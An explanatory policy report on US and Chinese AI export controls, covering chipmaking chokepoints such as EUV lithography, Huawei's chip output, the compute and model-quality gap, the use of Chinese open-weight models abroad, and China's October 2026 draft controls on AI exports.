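An export control achieves little if the buyers it targets can get something just as good elsewhere. The United States could restrict advanced AI chips because few companies make them, and nearly all are American or based in friendly countries. Many more companies build capable AI models, and several of the best are in China and publish their weights. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on its own AI technology but left foreigners free to use Chinese models online.

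### Few companies can make a leading chip

| Step | Main suppliers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Broadcom | United States |
| Making the chip | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Making the machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |

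ASML is the only company that sells lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto silicon, and the wavelength of its light limits how fine the pattern can be:

finest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. In a single exposure, k can't fall below 0.25. ASML's older immersion machines use light of 193 nanometers with an aperture of 1.35, so their limit is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometers. Its standard EUV machines use 13.5-nanometer light with an aperture of 0.33, which gives about 10 nanometers.

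China has never been able to buy an EUV machine. Its largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, prints finer lines with immersion machines by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that SMIC had made this way. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, so a factory gets fewer good chips from the same equipment.

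### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

The Dutch government has withheld a license for EUV sales to China since 2019. In January 2023 the United States persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict older equipment too. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023. The Dutch began to require licenses for ASML's more advanced immersion machines that September and for two older models a year later.

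Chinese factories used the delay to stock up on equipment. In the second quarter of 2024, China accounted for 49 percent of ASML's machine sales. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found in October 2025 that Chinese chipmakers had bought $38 billion of equipment in 2024 from the five largest suppliers, 66 percent more than in 2022. Much of this buying was legal, because the American, Dutch and Japanese lists differed and many rules covered only particular factories.

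The United States relied on the foreign direct product rule to restrict companies in other countries. In 2020 it used a version of the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. In December 2024 BIS extended the approach to chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory made abroad. It exempted equipment from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that it trusted to run similar controls, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. A government could therefore get its companies exempted from American rules by adopting comparable ones.

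Efforts to align these controls continued in 2026. A trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government reported in August that Japan had tightened its controls on chip equipment, and a later issue reported that BIS had made such equipment a focus of its work with allies. According to the same bulletin, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the MATCH Act in April. The act aims to bring allied equipment controls into line with American ones, and negotiators later put it in the same defense bill as the Chip Security Act.

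### What Chinese factories produce

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips by the performance of each and concludes that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030, but they think it is unlikely to catch up because export controls restrict the main ways it could expand.

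Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Under Huawei's 2025 plan, the 960 would perform 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 16,000, about the same as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Huawei has since announced a version with twice the planned 4-bit speed, which would raise the TPP to about 32,000. Nvidia's GB200 reached 40,000 in 2024, and its Rubin chip reaches about 140,000.

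Huawei can partly compensate by connecting more chips, but this uses more electricity and requires enough chips to connect. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company moved the training version of the 960 forward by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Peddie adds that some of the announced figures still need a datasheet to support them.

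Memory is another limit. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume, even though the country's main memory companies had a record year. Huawei sells chips with high-bandwidth memory under its own brand but hasn't named the manufacturer, so outsiders can't tell how much more of the memory Huawei can get.

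Chinese suppliers are nonetheless taking over their home market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expected Huawei and its competitor Cambricon to dominate sales of chips for AI servers, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast that domestic suppliers together will hold 90 percent of the market. A high market share doesn't mean that Chinese buyers have enough chips. If Nvidia stopped selling in China, domestic suppliers would have nearly the entire market without making any more chips.

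### Computing power and the gap between models

Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify in March 2025, and China about 15 percent. Their data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total. Epoch AI's later figures give China a similar share. Its smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the world total at more than 15 million, so China's share would be at most 13 percent.

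Chinese developers have described the shortage themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The following month Justin Lin, who then led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

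Domestic chips have not removed the problem. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips but, after repeated technical failures, went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei chips to run the model. Developers have an incentive to blame the controls for their own shortcomings, but DeepSeek also had a patriotic and commercial incentive to praise Huawei.

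The gap in model quality is much smaller than the gap in computing power. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to that average. According to the title of a chart in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA* (Saillofest, 2026), the gap has closed. Whether it has closed depends on the test, as the mixed results for Kimi K3 showed.

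Better training methods explain some of the difference. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer that waits seven months needs about 45 percent less. That does not make up for having a sixth or a seventh of the chips. But a country uses most of its chips to serve customers and run experiments, so even a developer with far fewer chips can set enough aside for one large training run. Distillation and published research also let it skip some experiments. The shortage would then mainly limit how many users Chinese companies can serve and how many ideas they can test, which fits what Lin described.

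### Three readings of the same record

| Reading | Best evidence | What it has trouble explaining |
|---|---|---|
| The controls slowed China | China's small share of computing power; developers' own complaints | Chinese models have stayed only months behind |
| The controls sped up China's chip industry | Huawei and Cambricon are replacing Nvidia in China | China was subsidizing chipmakers long before 2022 |
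| Gaps in the controls explain China's progress | Stockpiled equipment, smuggling, offshore rentals, chips designed to the line | Every control has gaps, so the claim is hard to disprove |

Graylin and Rosenwasser support the second reading and call the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template." But China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal in 2015. The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips, since they could lose access to Nvidia's at any time. Measuring this effect would require comparing the industry's growth with what the subsidies alone would have produced.

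Good evidence also supports the third reading. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC in one of Huawei's AI chips. Another Chinese company had apparently ordered the dies on Huawei's behalf. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million of them. Huawei puts two in each Ascend 910C, so they would be enough for about a million chips, or five years of production at the rate Kessler gave. Some of the apparent growth in Chinese chip manufacturing was therefore TSMC's production in Taiwan.

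The three readings can all be partly true. The controls could have slowed AI developers while helping chipmakers, and both effects could have been larger with fewer gaps. Even if the controls sped up Huawei, China is worse off until Huawei makes more computing power than China would otherwise have bought from abroad. That seems a long way off, since Huawei's output is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

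Some data would help separate them:

- Huawei's output of working chips, divided into those with dies from SMIC and those with dies from TSMC. Growth in the SMIC group would support the second reading.
- A breakdown of the computing power behind leading Chinese models into domestic, licensed, smuggled and rented chips. A large share from smuggling and rentals would support the third.
- Chinese releases after the rental rule of November 2026 takes full effect. If Chinese developers fall further behind in 2027, rented chips probably mattered. If they don't, either the chips mattered less or the developers found replacements.

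Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying Nvidia's H200 in order to create demand for domestic chips. Without that pressure, the sales could have helped measure how much the controls were protecting Huawei, by showing whether Chinese companies would drop it once they could buy Nvidia's better chip. Beijing's intervention weakens a common argument for selling to China, that sales keep the country dependent on American suppliers, because the Chinese government can protect Huawei even if Washington doesn't.

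### No ASML for models

No company dominates AI models the way ASML dominates lithography. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest closed models, and xAI and Meta also build large models. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun make capable models, and most of these companies publish their weights. With France's Mistral, that makes at least a dozen companies in three countries. The important difference for the US government is that it has no authority over the six Chinese companies and no alliance with China's government, which does.

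A developer has a monopoly when its model can do something no other model can. Anthropic may have had one in June 2026, when Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding software flaws. ASML has been the only seller of EUV lithography machines since it began selling them commercially, whereas a developer's lead usually lasts months. The government can use such a lead to give defenders more time, but can't base a lasting control on it.

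The scarcest inputs to a leading model are chips, which the chip controls already cover, and people. The United States attracts many of these people from abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo, which found that more than two-thirds of top AI researchers in the country trained elsewhere. A nationality-based control such as the June order can shut these researchers out of their own employer's models, so it threatens one of the few inputs in which the United States has a real advantage.

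### Chinese models in American companies

American companies use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough for many tasks. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples of this trend, which they consider a security risk. The chairs want to keep such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

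OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, publishes usage figures. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. The second figure covers only the top models, so the two aren't strictly comparable. OpenRouter also attracts developers who compare prices, and its figures exclude the many companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The figures show a large shift among developers who can switch easily, but they don't show that Chinese models have most of the American market.

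An American company that downloads a Chinese model doesn't depend on China the way Huawei depended on TSMC, because Beijing can't switch off the downloaded copy. Beijing could stop Chinese developers from publishing new versions, which would leave the company with an aging model until it found a replacement. A separate security objection is that a developer could have trained hidden weaknesses or political bias into the weights.

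### The foreign response to the June shutdown

Within days of the order against Anthropic, other suppliers were advertising models that Washington could not withdraw. Z.ai promoted its open GLM-5.2 as a model without borders. On June 14, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana said its Fugu Ultra offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Even Palantir, an American defense contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate."

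The shutdown strengthened existing calls for domestic AI in Europe and India. In February 2025, the European Commission had announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large data centers for training models. India approved about $1.25 billion for its national AI program in 2024, and in 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam to build a large language model. Both programs depend on American chips, so they can reduce reliance on American models sooner than on American hardware.

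Countries that build their own models often adapt a Chinese one. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both use Alibaba's Qwen as a base. This gives a government a copy that no foreign supplier can withdraw, at a small fraction of the cost of training from scratch. The June order may therefore have helped Alibaba more than it helped European or Indian developers.

These responses show what competitors thought customers wanted to hear, but not how many customers left Anthropic or stayed away after it restored access on July 1. A bank that has built its software around an Anthropic model may keep using it and add a second supplier to protect itself against another shutdown, which would cost Anthropic some sales.

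### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalog of prohibited and restricted exports. The public could comment until November 15. China had added recommendation algorithms to the catalog in August 2020, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok.

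The draft would ban the export of prohibited technologies and require a license to export restricted ones. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies across all fields. The prohibited group includes AI that generates and alters malicious code, models trained on the most sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve defense or critical infrastructure. AI that helps find software flaws would be restricted. The draft also covers design methods for AI chips and fast connections for large computing clusters.

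*What Is Going On With the "Chinese AI Ban"*, an explainer from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists criteria for general models that include more than 10^26 training operations, more than two trillion parameters, and ability among the world's top ten. The first figure is the same as in the American entry 4E091. A model drops out of the top ten when enough others pass it, so the ranking adjusts as models improve. But somebody has to choose the tests behind the ranking, and a developer could lose or gain the right to export because of what its competitors released that week.

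A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Installing a restricted model in a foreign customer's data center counts, but letting foreigners use it through an API, a website or an app does not, nor does providing a light version that runs on the user's own device. A Chinese company that installs the model on its own cloud abroad can get an automatic license.

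The controls exclude technology already in the public domain, so they would not affect Kimi K3, even though its 2.8 trillion parameters put it above the threshold. A developer publishing a similar model in future would need a license but could get it automatically. Caixin's *China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power* (2026) gives the same account of past and future releases. The draft as written would not end large Chinese open models, a possibility Saillofest raised, but it would give the government advance notice of each release and a procedure it could later tighten.

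That procedure began immediately, and since October 16 companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign control. Yuyuan Tantian reported on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about a stricter policy of limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

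### The Chinese and American choices compared

| Transaction | China's October 2026 draft | US entry 4E091, never enforced | US order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing the model in a foreign customer's data center | License for restricted models | License, with exceptions for companies from close allies | License |
| Use through a website or API | No license | No license | License for every foreign person |
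| Publishing the weights | Automatic license | Exempt | Did not arise, since Anthropic kept the weights private |
| Models covered | Several published tests, including size and ranking | 10^26 operations or more, unpublished weights | Two named models |

China's draft is therefore much closer to the American rule of January 2025 than to the American order of June 2026. Both governments started from the idea that something must leave the country to count as an export. Only the United States later tried to treat the use of a model as an export, which it did with two models for 18 days.

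China's choice suits its companies, which are trying to win foreign customers from better-known American competitors. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the draft as a clearer set of limits for Chinese companies expanding overseas. A rule against API access would have cut them off from those foreign customers. It would also have required them to check the nationality of users around the world, which Anthropic had just found it could not do.

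But the draft offers little protection against misuse. The Commerce Ministry justified the controls partly by the danger of AI attacks on critical infrastructure, but a foreign attacker could still use a restricted general model through its API. The American order addressed that danger directly, though far too broadly. Yuyuan Tantian contrasts China's technical criteria with American controls that depend on the buyer's country. The written criteria do differ in this way, but the draft also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed, so it doesn't treat all countries alike either.

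### Lost sales and trust, or a lost lead

William Reinsch, who ran American export controls in the 1990s, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that adversaries gain military advantages if the government controls too little. But if it controls too much, he argues, American companies lose the revenue that pays for their next products, and foreign customers turn to other suppliers. He lists night-vision equipment, communications satellites, powerful computers and encryption as earlier cases of excessive control.

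The satellite industry offers a close parallel to Sakana's advertising. In 1999 the United States put commercial communications satellites under its strict arms export rules. A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, responded by selling a satellite without controlled American parts, so customers could launch it on Chinese rockets. By the time Congress let the President relax the rules in 2012, foreign manufacturers had had more than a decade to establish themselves.

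Defenders of chip controls have a strong answer to concerns about lost revenue. China supplied about 13 percent of Nvidia's sales in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. The next year, Nvidia lost most of its sales of advanced chips there, yet its total revenue rose from about $130 billion to about $216 billion. When customers elsewhere want every chip TSMC can make, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to someone else. The lost sales will matter more if demand for AI chips falls or Huawei begins to compete widely abroad. The Straits Times reports that Huawei is already looking at Malaysia and Egypt.

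They can also point out that selling more doesn't keep the technology away from adversaries. Reinsch criticizes advocates of unrestricted exports for ignoring how much would reach China and Russia through careless sellers or criminals. He argues that leakage mattered less when the United States had no close competitor. Leakage of chips is a serious problem because China can't yet make enough good ones, and each one it gets adds to its computing capacity for years.

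The case against denying access is stronger for models than for chips. A customer who loses access to a hosted American model can download a Chinese one that is a few months behind it. A broad cutoff therefore loses the United States sales and moves ordinary users, and some dangerous ones, off systems that Americans can monitor.

Advocates of denial can still make a good case for briefly restricting a particular capability, because this gives defenders time to fix flaws. Foreign customers would also have less reason to leave if they could keep using the rest of the model. For the longer competition, Reinsch compares the two countries to marathon runners, each of whom can win by running faster or by tripping the other. He sees little promise in tripping, so he concludes that running faster "has always been the better answer."
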